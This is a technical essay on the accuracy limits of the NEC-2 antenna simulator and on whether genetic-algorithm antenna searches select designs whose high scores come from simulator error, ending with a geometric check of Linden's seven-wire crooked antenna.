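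NEC-2 may join wire ends that the designer meant to keep apart. It uses the positions of the wires' axes to determine whether ends are connected, and ignores the wires' thickness. With segments 10 mm long, it treats two ends as connected if they are less than about 0.01 mm apart. At 0.1 mm it treats them as separate, although real wires of 1 mm radius would be touching.

The same applies near the ground. Depending on one setting in the input file, NEC-2 can connect every segment of a horizontal wire to the ground if the wire's height is less than a thousandth of the segment length, which the user's guide calls a "disaster". Whatever the setting, the wire should be several radii above the ground for the thin-wire approximation to hold. Cebik lowered a vertical antenna with 36 horizontal wires of 1 mm radius until their axes were 0.2 mm above the ground, where nearly half of each wire would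 have been buried. NEC-2 gave no warning, and its results changed smoothly as the antenna was lowered.

### Close parallel wires

NEC ignores the crowding of current to one side when wires run close together. Burke measured the effect of this by simulating a pair of parallel wires and working out their characteristic impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in a wave travelling along them. For wires of diameter d whose centres are a distance s apart, the exact value in ohms is about

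Z = 120 arccosh(s/d)

The thin-wire results departed from this formula when s/d fell below about 2. A model that divided the surface of each wire into small patches, so that the current could crowd to one side, followed the formula down to s/d = 1.1. Two filaments on the axes of the wires would have an impedance of 120 ln(2s/d), which gives 166 ohms instead of 158 at s/d = 2 (5% too high) and 95 ohms instead of 53 at s/d = 1.1.

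The alignment of segments on neighbouring wires also affects accuracy. The field close to a wire varies along each segment, so NEC samples it in the wrong places if the neighbouring wire's match points are not aligned with those segments. According to Linden, Peng and colleagues therefore recommend segmenting close parallel wires identically.

Cebik, in *The Average Gain Test*, placed a shorter, unconnected wire next to a 14 MHz dipole, with both wires one inch thick. At a spacing of 12 inches, NEC-2 gave a gain of 2.2 dBi and a resistance of 75 ohms, which are normal for a dipole. It gave 2.4 dBi and 74 ohms at 4 inches, and 3.3 dBi and 61 ohms at 2 inches. The 1.1 dB rise in gain between 12 and 2 inches is a simulation error. At 2 inches, s/d was 2, and the results for Burke's equal-length wires were only beginning to go wrong at that ratio. Misaligned segments may therefore account for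 much of Cebik's error, but he did not test misalignment and close spacing separately.

### Junctions of unequal radius

Burke found that where a thick wire meets a thin one, NEC-2 converges to the wrong answer as segments are added, because it puts the current on the wire's axis and forces it to vary smoothly across the step in radius. *Recent improvements to the model for wire antennas in the code NEC* (Burke, 1989) describes correcting this by moving the current to the wire's surface and the match points to its axis. NEC-4 adopted this change.

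A table in *Within the Lines* gives NEC-2's results for several 14 MHz dipoles made of tubes that get thinner towards the ends. It compares them with dipoles of uniform thickness that should perform the same.

| Tube diameters, centre to end (inches) | NEC-2, stepped dipole | NEC-2, uniform equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.75 (step far from centre) | 2.14 dBi; 73 + j4 | 2.12 dBi; 72 + j0 |
| 1.0, 0.75 (step near centre) | 2.22 dBi; 72 + j5 | 2.13 dBi; 72 − j1 |
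| 1.25, 1.0, 0.75 | 2.32 dBi; 73 + j11 | 2.13 dBi; 72 + j0 |
| 2.5, 1.0, 0.75 | 2.82 dBi; 68 + j17 | 2.13 dBi; 72 + j1 |

All the errors overstate the gain, by up to 0.7 dB, and they grow as the step gets larger or closer to the centre. For a folded dipole, which is a long, narrow loop, the computed gain is too low when the two wires differ in thickness. With one wire half an inch thick and the other about a twelfth of an inch, NEC-2 computed 0.69 dBi and 375 ohms. MININEC, a program that handles unequal radii better, computed 2.21 dBi and 531 ohms, and the textbook formula also gives a resistance of 530 to 535 ohms. When both wires were half an inch thick, the two programs agreed almost perfectly.

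Cebik also built one of the problem cases, a rectangular loop for 146 MHz with thick horizontal bars and thin vertical wires. NEC-2 predicted that the loop would resonate with vertical wires 29.15 inches long, while NEC-4 predicted 32.2 inches and MININEC 33.7. The loop actually resonated at 33.75 inches, give or take three-eighths of an inch, so NEC-2's prediction was about 14% too short.

NEC can accurately model some junctions between wires of different diameters. If the wires of one diameter are arranged symmetrically, like the spokes of a "capacity hat" at the end of a dipole, their radiation largely cancels. For such antennas, Cebik found that NEC-2 and MININEC agreed on spoke length to within 1 or 2%, and measurements supported the results.

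### Which results suffer most

Linden's literature review cites Austin and Fourie's finding that an accurate impedance requires careful modelling of the wires near the feed, but an accurate radiation pattern does not. A local error in the current contributes little to the distant field. A *normalised* pattern, which gives the field in each direction relative to the strongest, is also unaffected by any error that scales all the fields equally.

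Impedance, absolute gain and efficiency (the fraction of the input power that the antenna radiates) all depend on the computed current at the feed, so an error in that current affects all three.

The pattern is less robust when an antenna has several wires that affect one another, because an error in one wire's reactance changes its current and so the balance of currents between the wires. Cebik modelled a two-element Yagi for 7.1 MHz with rods that tapered steeply from 4.7 inches to half an inch. NEC-2 calculated a front-to-back ratio (the strength of the forward signal relative to the backward one) of just above 8 dB for the tapered rods and about 10.6 dB for equivalent rods of uniform thickness. This ratio does not depend on the input power, so the shape of the pattern had changed.

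### The average gain test

The *average gain test* checks whether the power that a model radiates equals the power fed into it. The user removes all resistance from the model, places it in free space, and has NEC compute the gain over the whole sphere, typically every one or two degrees. The average is

G_avg = P_rad / P_in

where P_rad is the total radiated power. A lossless antenna has to radiate everything it receives, so G_avg should be 1. Over a perfect, infinite ground plane it should be 2, because all the power goes into half the sphere. Burke explains why the test works: the total radiated power is insensitive to errors in the current, so a departure from 1 mostly reflects an error in the input resistance.

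Cebik gives a commonly used scale for average gain test scores. A model that scores between 0.95 and 1.05 passes and is probably very accurate. One between 0.90 and 1.10 is usable for most purposes, and one between 0.80 and 1.20 may be useful but needs improvement. Anything outside that range is suspect. Cebik's *The Average Gain Test Revisited* reports a score of 0.9957 for a thin dipole with nine segments and 1.0000 for one with 101.

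The average gain, G_avg, can also be used to correct the reported gain. The error in decibels is 10 log₁₀ G_avg, so an average of 1.26 means that the reported gain is 1.0 dB too high in every direction, and 8.5 dBi should be corrected to 7.5 dBi. For antennas near resonance, Cebik's *Some Basic Guideline Graphics for NEC* gives the rule of multiplying the reported resistance by G_avg. With the same average of 1.26, 40 ohms would become about 50.

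Both corrections work fairly well for the dipole with a neighbour 2 inches away. Correcting for its G_avg of 1.29 lowers the gain from 3.3 to 2.2 dBi and raises the resistance from 61 to 79 ohms. At the wide spacing, the gain was 2.2 dBi and the resistance was 75 ohms.

The resistance rule assumes that the computed current is right and the voltage is wrong, which is not always true. For a folded dipole with wires of one inch and about a twelfth of an inch, Cebik obtained a G_avg of 0.75, a gain of 0.97 dBi and a resistance of just under 400 ohms. Adding 1.25 dB brings the gain to the correct value of 2.2 dBi, but multiplying the resistance by 0.75 lowers it to about 300 ohms, even further from the expected 530. The gain correction can also fail. The tapered Yagi had a G_avg of 1.25 and a reported gain of 6.2 dBi, which the rule reduces to 5.2, whereas the model with uniform rods gave 5.8.

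A good average does not prove that a model is right. The test compares total powers, so it can miss an error in reactance or in the shape of the pattern. Cebik found three bad models that passed:

- A square loop with thick horizontal and thin vertical wires scored 0.99. NEC-2 gave its impedance as 170 + j122 ohms, while MININEC put it close to 135 ohms.
- A triangular loop fed at a corner scored 0.96 even with few segments, although it needed many before its results settled.
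- A beam antenna with sharp angles between wires of very different thickness scored 0.96. Its results never settled, whatever the number of segments.

A model with crossed wires or accidentally joined ends can also pass a power-balance check, because its power may balance perfectly even if it isn't the antenna the designer intended.

Users therefore combine the test with a *convergence test*. They increase the number of segments, by 50% at a time in URE's version, until the gain and impedance stop changing. This would reveal the errors in the triangle and the beam. However, each increase reduces Δ/a, which can take a thick wire outside the allowed range. NEC-2 can also converge to a wrong answer where the radius changes. Cebik knew of no systematic study of which geometries pass or fail the two tests, and regarded measurements of a real antenna as the final check.

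## Why would a search settle on the simulator's errors?

NEC's errors go in both directions. It overstates the gain of a dipole that tapers in steps and understates the gain of a folded dipole with unequal wires. An engineer who models a single antenna may encounter either kind of error. A genetic algorithm compares thousands of antennas and keeps those with the best scores, so antennas with overstated gains accumulate among the ones it keeps.

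### Choosing the highest reading

For any candidate,

reported gain = true gain + error

A design can therefore rank first because it is good, because its error is large and positive, or for both reasons. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. In one of the paper's examples, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, and all of that is error.

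The effect is much stronger if a few candidates have far larger errors than the rest. In an invented example, a search evaluates 10,000 antennas whose true gains average 5 dB with a standard deviation of 1 dB. For 9,900 of them, the geometry is valid and NEC's error is negligible. The other 100 break a validity rule, which adds an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 dB. The true gains and the errors are normally distributed and independent of each other.

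The best reading in each group depends on how far the highest of n random draws lies above the average. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give this distance, in standard deviations, as about

(0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴

which is 3.85 for 9,900 designs and 2.50 for 100. The readings of the invalid designs have a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²), or 5.1 dB.

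| | Valid designs | Invalid designs |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,900 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of reported gain | 1 dB | 5.1 dB |
| Best reported gain | 8.9 dB | 17.8 dB |
| True gain of that design, on average | 8.9 dB | 5.5 dB |

The last figure is so low because true gain accounts for only 1/26 of the variance in the invalid group's readings, so only 1/26 of the winner's 12.8 dB lead over the average is real. The search returns an antenna barely better than average instead of one with a true gain of 9 dB.

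About 22 of the 100 invalid designs have a higher simulated gain than the best valid one, so an algorithm that bred only from its top 20 would have almost no valid parents. Even with only three invalid designs among the 10,000, the chance that one of them ranks first is better than even. The size of the error matters more than the number of invalid designs. With 100 invalid designs, the best invalid and best valid designs have equal simulated gain when the standard deviation of the error is about 1.2 dB. The false gains that Cebik found, at most 0.7 dB in stepped dipoles and 1.1 dB in closely spaced wires, would therefore put an invalid design first only some of the time. Crossed wires can cause much larger errors. Two of Linden's early tree-shaped antennas showed gains of up to 20.7 dBi, which Linden thought were very likely false.

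Real errors need not follow a bell curve, either. NEC calculates gain by dividing by the input power. If the computed power can be anywhere near zero, as it can for very small loops, errors become only about ten times rarer with each further 10 dB of false gain. On the bell curve in the example, an error above 20 dB is about 700 times rarer than one above 10 dB.

Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure becomes a worse guide once somebody optimises it, and the size of the effect can depend on how the measure's error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak version of the law when the error is normally distributed, but with a power-law error the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works through a case where the error has a much heavier tail than the goal,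 and there a very high reading is much more likely to come from a large error than from real merit.

The outcome also depends on which designs have the errors. If the errors are independent of the true value and have thin tails, harder selection still improves the true value, though slowly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example where large errors occur only among options within one standard deviation of the average. The highest readings then all come from that group, so further searching keeps selecting from it. Nobody seems to have measured which case applies to wire antennas.

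Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the example, this would cut the 17.8 dB reading to 5.5 dB, but only if the program could identify the design as one of the unreliable group. Shrinking every reading by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking. Running NEC again doesn't help either, because it makes the same error on the same input.

### When the errors do no harm

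An error that only lowers scores can make the search discard a good design, but it can't make a design win on a falsely high score. Linden writes that when wires cross away from their ends, NEC-2 may show no gain at all or a falsely high gain. Selection removes the designs that were scored too low, so an engineer who looks only at finished designs will think the errors are more one-sided than they are.

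A score can also be insensitive to an error. Linden's score for the crooked-wire antenna adds up squared departures from the average gain, so an error that raises the gain by the same amount in every direction cancels out. Errors in the shape of the pattern still affect the score. So does a uniform error in a very weak antenna, because the score replaces any average below −10 dB with −10 dB. An antenna with a true average of −13 dB would get a penalty of 1,188 × 3², or 10,692 points, far above the limit of 800 for an acceptable design. If the simulator overstated the gain by 3 dB in every direction, that penalty would disappear.

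Linden's first score for Yagi antennas had no such protection. The program minimised

F = −G + C × VSWR

where G is the forward gain in dB and C is 1 if the VSWR is above 3 and 0.1 otherwise. Every false decibel of gain improves this score by a full point, whereas improving the VSWR from 3 to a perfect 1 is worth only 0.2 points.

### How free encodings produce bad geometry

The number of invalid candidates depends largely on the encoding, the rule that turns genes into wires. An encoding that lets corner points fall anywhere in a box, as the crooked-wire one does, routinely produces sharp bends. Any three random points form a triangle, and the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, so the average angle between two successive wires is 60 degrees. If the box didn't limit each wire's direction, the average would be 90 degrees. Even then, about 7% of bends would be sharper than 30 degrees,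 and a chain with six bends would have at least one of these about a third of the time.

A tighter size limit forces more folding. A quarter-wavelength of wire needs at least three straight pieces to fit into a cube a twentieth of a wavelength on a side, and those pieces have to lie close together. Some searches select for small size, including the one in *Design of Electrically Small Wire Antennas Using a Pareto Genetic Algorithm* (Choo, Rogers and Ling, 2005), which used NEC to simulate multi-segment wires and also selected for bandwidth and efficiency.

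Any two wires can cross, so the number of possible crossings grows faster than the number of wires. Seven wires make 21 pairs, and 25 wires, the most that Linden allowed in one experiment with trees, make 300. In a flat design, two straight wires with random ends in a square cross 23% of the time, so eight of them would have six or seven crossings on average. In three dimensions, two lines almost never meet exactly, but wires have thickness and can overlap even when their center lines don't meet.

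Linden tried a design in which one set of genes placed seven points in space and another set chose which points each of eight wires connected. Wires could share a point, run in parallel or be disconnected from the rest. In the tree antennas, each wire could have several others growing from its end, and in the first runs every wire was a single segment 0.075 wavelengths long. To mate two trees, the program swapped whole branches between them. A branch that was clear of its neighbours in one parent can pass through a wire when moved to the other, so two valid parents can have an invalid child.

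Smith and Baginski, in *Multi-bend antenna optimization by genetic algorithms*, also let wires branch in arbitrary directions. Over ten trials of each combination of depth and branching, the branching antennas had much higher average fitness than the unbranched ones. Baginski calls all the designs realisable, but their summary doesn't mention measurements or a check for crossed wires. More branches give the search more ways both to shape the radiation pattern and to break the simulator's rules, and a fitness figure doesn't show which of these raised it.

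Casula and Mazzarella (2012), in *Structure-Based Evolutionary Design Applied to Wire Antennas*, set no limit on the number of wires. The genes in their algorithm are instructions in a small construction program: add a wire, start a branch at its end, change direction, or stretch the last wire. Their software discards antennas whose elements intersect or come too close. A similar check can be necessary with simulators other than NEC. Rolla, Reynolds and colleagues (2024), in *Design of Antennas from Primitive Shapes Using Genetic Algorithms*, used XFdtd and had to add a step to prevent short circuits when they let an algorithm assemble antennas from simple solids.

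Linden's Yagi encoding has almost none of these problems. An antenna with N rods has N genes for their lengths, N − 1 for the gaps between them and one for the wire's diameter. The rods are always straight and parallel, so there are no bends, junctions or crossings for the simulator to model inaccurately. Linden gives the minimum gap as 0.05 wavelengths, or 35 mm at 432 MHz. One of the published designs has a gap of 21 mm, which is below that minimum but still 3.5 times the diameter of the thickest wire allowed.

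Measurements of these Yagis show no sign that the search exploited an error. Linden built an evolved Yagi and a conventional one of the same length, both at quarter scale. NEC-2 had predicted a gain of 17.6 dBi for the evolved antenna and about 17.1 for the conventional one, and the measured peaks were 17.0 and 16.2. If the search had chosen the evolved design because of false gain, its measured gain should have fallen further below the prediction than the conventional antenna's did. Its shortfall was slightly smaller, although the difference is within the measurement uncertainty.

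### Many antennas with the same far field

Casula and Mazzarella argue that a free encoding creates a second difficulty, which would exist even with a perfect simulator. The far field, meaning the field at a great distance, has far fewer degrees of freedom than an antenna with unlimited wires. Huge numbers of different structures therefore produce practically the same pattern. Adding or removing a piece of wire much shorter than a wavelength hardly changes it. Finding an antenna from its far field is thus *ill-conditioned*, and they warn that different starting populations can end in completely different final ones, possibly all poor. (This is separate from the ill-posedness of the thin-wire equation, where the antenna is known and the current is not.)

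Ill-conditioning also makes simulator errors more dangerous, because when many structures have nearly the same true score, a small error can determine which one the search selects.

Their remedy is to include the input impedance in the score. The impedance depends on the fields close to the antenna, so it differs between structures with similar far fields. A usable antenna has to match its cable anyway, so this adds almost no new requirement. They combine the average VSWR over the band with the average gain, and multiply the result by a factor for size. They also expected that a low reactance across the band would keep out superdirective antennas, discussed below.

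The requirement removes designs with a reported resistance near zero, where false gains can be largest. But NEC also computes the impedance, and less reliably than the pattern. Suppose an antenna's actual resistance is 500 ohms and NEC reports 50. By Cebik's correction rule, its reported gain would be 10 dB too high. It would also appear perfectly matched to a 50-ohm cable, so a single error would improve both parts of the score.

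Casula and Mazzarella's own results show that the impedance requirement is not enough. Assuming perfectly conducting wire, they evolved Antenna 2A for a band around 500 MHz. It was only 0.33 by 0.22 by 0.4 wavelengths in size. Its VSWR stayed below 2 over a 14% bandwidth, and its computed directivity (gain with losses left out) was 26 dBi. When they recalculated it in copper, the VSWR stayed much the same, but the efficiency was so low that they called the antenna unusable. A second search that assumed copper produced Antenna 2B, which had about six times the volume, a directivity of 20 dBi and an efficiency of 90%.

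### Superdirective antennas

Casula and Mazzarella describe Antenna 2A as close to superdirective. A *superdirective* antenna is more directional than its size would normally allow. The usual benchmark is the Chu-Harrington limit, which is (kR)² + 2kR for an antenna inside a sphere of radius R, where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. Such an antenna works by making strong currents in neighbouring conductors nearly cancel. The simulation may be accurate, but the design is very sensitive to resistance and small construction errors, and it usually works only over a narrow band.

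Uziel, Vovchuk and colleagues built a supergain antenna, described in *Genetically Synthesized Supergain Broadband Wire-Bundle Antenna* (2023). A genetic algorithm adjusted the positions and lengths of eight unconnected wires parallel to a ninth, which carried the signal. At 6 GHz the computed directivity was 9.01 dBi and the measured directivity was 9.15 dBi, so the high directivity was real. The measured gain, which includes losses, was 6.15 dBi instead of the predicted 8.81 dBi, although they had cut the wires to within 0.03 mm and positioned them to within 0.01 mm under a microscope. The bandwidth was 13%, which is unusually wide for this kind of antenna.

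By its printed dimensions, this antenna fits into a sphere with a radius of about 0.28 wavelengths, as does Antenna 2A. The limit for that radius is about 8.2 dBi. Uziel and colleagues' antenna exceeds it by about 1 dB, and Antenna 2A exceeds it by about 18 dB with a similar bandwidth. Real superdirectivity on that scale should come with an extremely narrow bandwidth, so much of Antenna 2A's 26 dBi may well be simulator error. Antenna 2B is also more than 5 dB above the limit for its size. Casula and Mazzarella report no measurements of Antenna 2A or 2B.

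The copper calculation can't distinguish a superdirective antenna from a simulator error, because resistance wastes power wherever the computed currents are large, whether those currents are real or spurious. An average gain test could help, because a correctly modelled superdirective antenna would pass it. The same doubt applies to Linden's early Yagi searches, which kept producing extraordinarily low impedances. Linden believed that these antennas were in supergain and added VSWR to the score to exclude them, but a wrongly computed resistance would have looked the same.

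### Qualities missing from the score

An evolved antenna can also perform poorly even when NEC models it correctly, because the score left something out. Linden scored his high-gain Yagis only at 432 MHz. One reached 17.6 dBi there, but its gain was 16.5 dBi at 436 MHz and 6.4 dBi at 440 MHz, where the conventional antenna still had 17.1 dBi. The evolved antenna's backward radiation was only 13 dB below the main beam, compared with 22 dB for the conventional design. NEC-2 had computed all of this, and measurements confirmed the sharp drop in gain above the design frequency.

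Changing the score can fix this kind of failure. When Linden added terms for backward and sideways radiation, the search found a Yagi of the same length with its backward radiation 25 dB down and a gain of 17.4 dBi. Adding terms helps much less with simulator error if the new terms are calculated from the same faulty currents.

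## Did the first crooked-wire antennas stay within the rules?

The first crooked-wire antennas show how well a free search follows NEC's rules in practice. Linden and Edward Altshuler, who had introduced him to wire-antenna design, built and measured two of them. The thesis includes the NEC input file for one, so anyone can check its geometry against the rules.

### The search and its winners

The antennas were meant for satellite links at 1600 MHz, where the wavelength is 187 mm. The cube that held the corners was half a wavelength, or 94 mm, on a side. Each coordinate had 32 possible values, about 3 mm apart. Linden chose that spacing because nobody could build the antenna much more accurately than that.

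In the first runs, the program tried chains of five, six, seven and eight wires. It used a population of 500 and kept the better half of each generation. It flipped up to 20 bits among the 250 children and stopped after 90 generations.

The seven-wire antenna scored best, at about 330 (lower is better), and the six-wire antenna scored about 450. Antennas with five or eight wires scored somewhat worse. In the simulation, the seven-wire antenna's gain varied by less than 4 dB over the sky above 10 degrees elevation, and the six-wire antenna's by about 5 dB. The seven-wire antenna is only 87 mm high but contains 465 mm of wire, or two and a half wavelengths.

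Linden then tuned the algorithm. Raising the population from 50 to 500 halved the average final score, from 5,186 to 2,590, but took ten times as many simulations. In a later round, the program finished each run with a hill climb, a series of small random changes that it kept only if they improved the score. With the best settings from that round, 11 of 24 runs got below 800, the limit for an acceptable antenna. The best score from any binary run was 223. A version that stored each coordinate as an ordinary decimal number reached 185 in a single run of 24,879 simulations. The antennas that scored 223 and 185 look quite different.

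Linden scored the 360,270 random shapes to see whether a simpler search would work. The logarithms of their scores followed a nearly normal curve. The average score was about 22,000, and 95% of the scores lay between 8,300 and 57,000. From this curve he estimated the chance that a random shape would be acceptable as 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. That figure matches an acceptable score limit of 500. For the stated limit of 800, the same curve gives about 3 × 10⁻¹². Both figures extrapolate far beyond the sample. The curve is a little off even at a score of 4,000, where it predicts 74 shapes below that score, but there were 53.

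When he started hill climbs from those 53 shapes, about a quarter ended below 800. Including the random sampling, this method needed more than 27,000 simulations per acceptable antenna, three times as many as the genetic algorithm. Simulated annealing, another kind of randomised search, needed about 13,000.

### What the measurements confirmed

Altshuler did much of the building and measuring. A horn antenna in a chamber lined with absorbing material sent a right-hand circularly polarized signal towards the test antenna. Altshuler and Linden recorded how the strength of the received signal changed with elevation at azimuths of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees.

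The six-wire antenna worked best at 1550 MHz instead of 1600, which Linden attributes to inexact construction. With that shift taken into account, its measured patterns matched the computed ones very well. In their patent, Altshuler and Linden call the agreement excellent for both antennas, considering that the antennas were "somewhat crudely fabricated".

The gap was larger for the seven-wire antenna, whose signal above 10 degrees varied by about 6 dB when measured but by less than 4 dB in the simulation. The thesis abstract gives only the 4 dB figure, along with a statement that measurements verified the results. That is fair only if something other than the antenna caused the extra variation, and Linden attributes most of it to the ground plane.

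The search used NEC to simulate antennas over an infinite ground plane, but the real antenna stood on a sheet only 6.4 wavelengths across. According to *Structure Modeling Guidelines*, the mirror image that NEC uses for an infinite, perfect ground is exact and only doubles the time needed to fill the matrix. On a finite sheet, waves that reach the edges scatter and interfere with the direct signal, which causes ripples in the pattern and weakens it near the horizon.

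NEC can represent the sheet as a grid of wires. Linden lists two rules for such grids, from Peng and colleagues: the wires should be no more than a tenth of a wavelength apart, and their total surface area should equal that of the sheet. With that spacing, a 1.2-metre sheet would need more than 8,000 segments, compared with about 39 for the antenna itself.

Linden simulated the finished antenna on the finite ground sheet and compared the results along the cut at 90 degrees. The signal there varied by about 1 dB in the infinite-ground model and about 5 dB in the measurements. The finite-ground model put the peaks and dips in the right places but made them more pronounced than measured.

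This is good evidence that the sheet caused the ripples, but weaker evidence about the currents in the crooked wire, because the positions of the ripples depend largely on where the edges are. A 1 dB error from a badly modelled corner would be hard to see among 5 dB ripples.

The measured patterns were also relative, so they would not have revealed whether NEC had overstated the gain by the same amount in every direction. Linden measured the VSWR of all the antennas in the thesis, but his chapter on the crooked-wire designs gives no VSWR or impedance figures. The reported measurements therefore test only the shape of the pattern, which was nearly all that counted toward the score.

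The pattern's behaviour at other frequencies is better evidence that it is real. The program scored each design only at 1600 MHz, yet the seven-wire antenna's computed and measured patterns both stayed fairly flat from 1300 to 1900 MHz. If the even coverage had depended on a delicate balance of currents, whether real or produced by NEC's errors, it would probably have disappeared a short way from 1600 MHz.

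The infinite ground used in the simulations probably did the search little harm. Every candidate was simulated over the same ground, and a real sheet would have added ripples to all of them. Linden saw similar ripples in another antenna, a monopole with a folded loop of wire attached, measured over a sheet of the same size. Some designs send more of their signal along the ground than others, so the effect would have varied and a few candidates might have changed places in the ranking. But an antenna could not have gained much from the missing edges.

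### Which limits the search enforced

An appendix to the thesis lists the limits of NEC-2. Most are validity rules from the program's manual and from Peng and colleagues, including those on intersecting wires and on match points inside other wires. Another is that the modeled wire should have about the same radius as the real wire.

Linden also lists 11 papers that compare NEC with measurements, theory or other programs. They cover antennas on ships and a helicopter, the cargo bay of the space shuttle, a power line, several loops and similar structures. Engineers designed all of these structures, so the papers provide little evidence of how accurately NEC simulates a wire with six arbitrary bends.

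Linden recommends building limits into the genes so that the program can't produce an invalid design. Where this is too awkward, the program can check each design before simulating it and penalize larger violations more heavily. In the patent, Altshuler and Linden similarly advise designers to make sure that the genes can't produce errors that would crash the simulation or that the cost function doesn't account for.

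Linden writes that every design his searches could produce met the constraints, but the only constraints he names for the crooked-wire antenna are the size of the cube, the position of the feed and the number of wires in series. His chapter on that antenna describes no minimum angle, no minimum distance between wires and no test for crossings. A no-crossing rule appears only later in the thesis, for a flat antenna in which wires can connect any two points. A crooked-wire antenna could therefore break NEC's rules unless chance or the scoring happened to prevent it.

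### Checking the seven-wire antenna

Linden did not publish a check of the finished antenna against his list. The calculations below are new and use the corner coordinates and the 1 mm wire radius in his input file. The segment counts also come from that file, except the count of six for wire 1, which is inferred from the others. Those all fit a rule that no segment may be longer than a fifteenth of a wavelength, or 12.5 mm.

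| Wire | Length (mm) | Segments | Segment length Δ (mm) | Δ/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.4 | 6 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 60.3 | 5 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 61.7 | 5 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 8 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 62.4 | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 46.3 | 4 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 7 | 64.7 | 6 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

The segments are between 0.058 and 0.067 wavelengths long, which is below the general limit of 0.1 but slightly above the 0.05 that the NEC-2 guidelines suggest for critical regions. Every Δ/a is above 8, the minimum for keeping the field error within 1% with the ordinary kernel. The wire is also thin enough, with a circumference of 3% of a wavelength.

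No wires cross. Wires 3, 4 and 5 lie in one vertical plane, so wires 3 and 5 could easily have met, but they stay about 30 mm apart. Among wires that do not share a corner, wires 2 and 4 pass closest, with their axes coming within 10 mm of each other. That is five wire diameters, which satisfies Cebik's advice to leave several diameters between wires.

The antennas could still break the rules at their bends. For each bend, the next table gives the distance from the nearest match point to the axis of the other wire. This distance should be more than 1 mm. The last column shows how far from the corner the two wires overlap.

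| Wires | Angle | Match point to other axis (mm) | Length of overlap (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 32.7° | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 35.3° | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 3 and 4 | 37.5° | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 and 5 | 9.7° | 1.01 | 11.8 |
| 5 and 6 | 87.2° | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 6 and 7 | 49.6° | 4.1 | 2.2 |

Five of the bends are comfortable, but wires 4 and 5 fold back on each other almost like a closed pair of scissors. In millimetres, wire 4 runs from (−31.8, −28.7, 77.5) to (−31.8, 43.9, 14.0), and wire 5 runs from there to (−31.8, 4.5, 62.4). Seen from the corner they share, the two wires point along

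u = (0, −72.6, 63.5) and v = (0, −39.4, 48.4)

The angle θ between them follows from

cos θ = (72.6 × 39.4 + 63.5 × 48.4) / (96.45 × 62.41) = 0.9858

which gives θ = 9.68°. Wire 4 has eight segments, so its nearest match point is a sixteenth of its length, or 6.03 mm, from the corner. The distance of that point from the axis of wire 5 is

6.03 × sin 9.68° = 1.01 mm

Wire 5 has a radius of 1 mm, so the match point lies outside it by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The nearest match point on wire 5 is 1.05 mm from the axis of wire 4. The solid wires overlap up to a distance from the corner of

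1 / tan 4.84° = 11.8 mm

which is 98% of a segment on wire 4.

These distances are measured from the centre line of each wire, as in the guidelines. *Differences Between NEC-2, NEC-1, and AMP2* places the actual observation points on the wire's surface, 1 mm from the centre line. The surface of wire 4 is almost on wire 5's axis on the side facing wire 5, and 1.4 mm from that axis at right angles to the plane of the two wires. The 1.01 mm distance is therefore useful for checking the rule, but it is not the exact distance NEC uses in its equations.

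The antenna therefore passes the guidelines as written. The rule for this corner requires Δ/a to be above 11.9, and wire 4 has 12.1. But the antenna clearly fails Cebik's stricter recommendation to keep the overlap out of the middle third of each segment, which would require a Δ/a of about 35. Changing the number of segments can't fix that, because with this wire the segments would have to be 35 mm long, which is nearly a fifth of a wavelength and too long. Keeping the present segments would require a wire no more than about 0.34 mm in radius.

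### The kernel setting

Linden also makes a small mistake in labelling the input file, describing the line "EK 0" as selecting the simplest type of thin-wire approximation. According to the NEC-2 user's guide page on this command, *Extended Thin-Wire Kernal (EK)*, a zero or a blank turns the extended kernel on, and −1 returns to the ordinary one. Without an EK line, NEC-2 uses the ordinary kernel. *Appreciating EK* also uses "EK 0" to turn the extended kernel on.

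The file therefore ran with the extended kernel. This is consistent with Linden's list, which gives that kernel's limits for thick wires.

The extended kernel should have made almost no difference to the antenna. In *Appreciating EK*, turning it on for a straight dipole with a Δ/a of 5.4 left the gain at 2.18 dBi and changed the resistance from 92.0 to 90.7 ohms. For a square loop with a Δ/a of 5, the gain again did not change, and the resistance changed by less than half an ohm. The crooked wire has a Δ/a of about 11 or more, and the two kernels agree even more closely at such ratios. At the bends, including the one between wires 4 and 5, NEC-2 uses the ordinary kernel whatever the setting.

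### Did the sharp corner help the score?

The guidelines warn about sharp corners, so the computed current near this one is probably inaccurate, but that error may not affect the pattern much. Current flows towards the corner along wire 4 and back out along wire 5. Where the wires overlap, the two currents are nearly equal and opposite, and the wires' axes are at most 2 mm apart. Together the currents produce a distant field only about a sixth as strong as either would alone, so even a sizeable error in them changes that field little. An error could still matter indirectly, by changing how much current reaches wires 5, 6 and 7.

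If wires pointed in random directions, about one bend in 140 would be at least as sharp as this one, and about 4% of seven-wire antennas would have at least one such bend. The cube makes sharp bends more common than that, so the sample of 360,270 random designs must have contained about 15,000 antennas with such a bend, or more. Yet only 53 antennas of any kind scored below 4,000. These scores came from NEC and include its errors, so a very sharp bend plainly does not produce a good score by itself.

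This is partly because Linden's score required nearly equal gain in 1,188 directions. An arbitrary error in the current is more likely to spoil that evenness than to create it, whereas a search for high gain can reward any error that overstates a single gain value. The sample doesn't rule out a rare corner whose error happened to smooth the pattern, and genetic algorithms are good at finding such rare cases.

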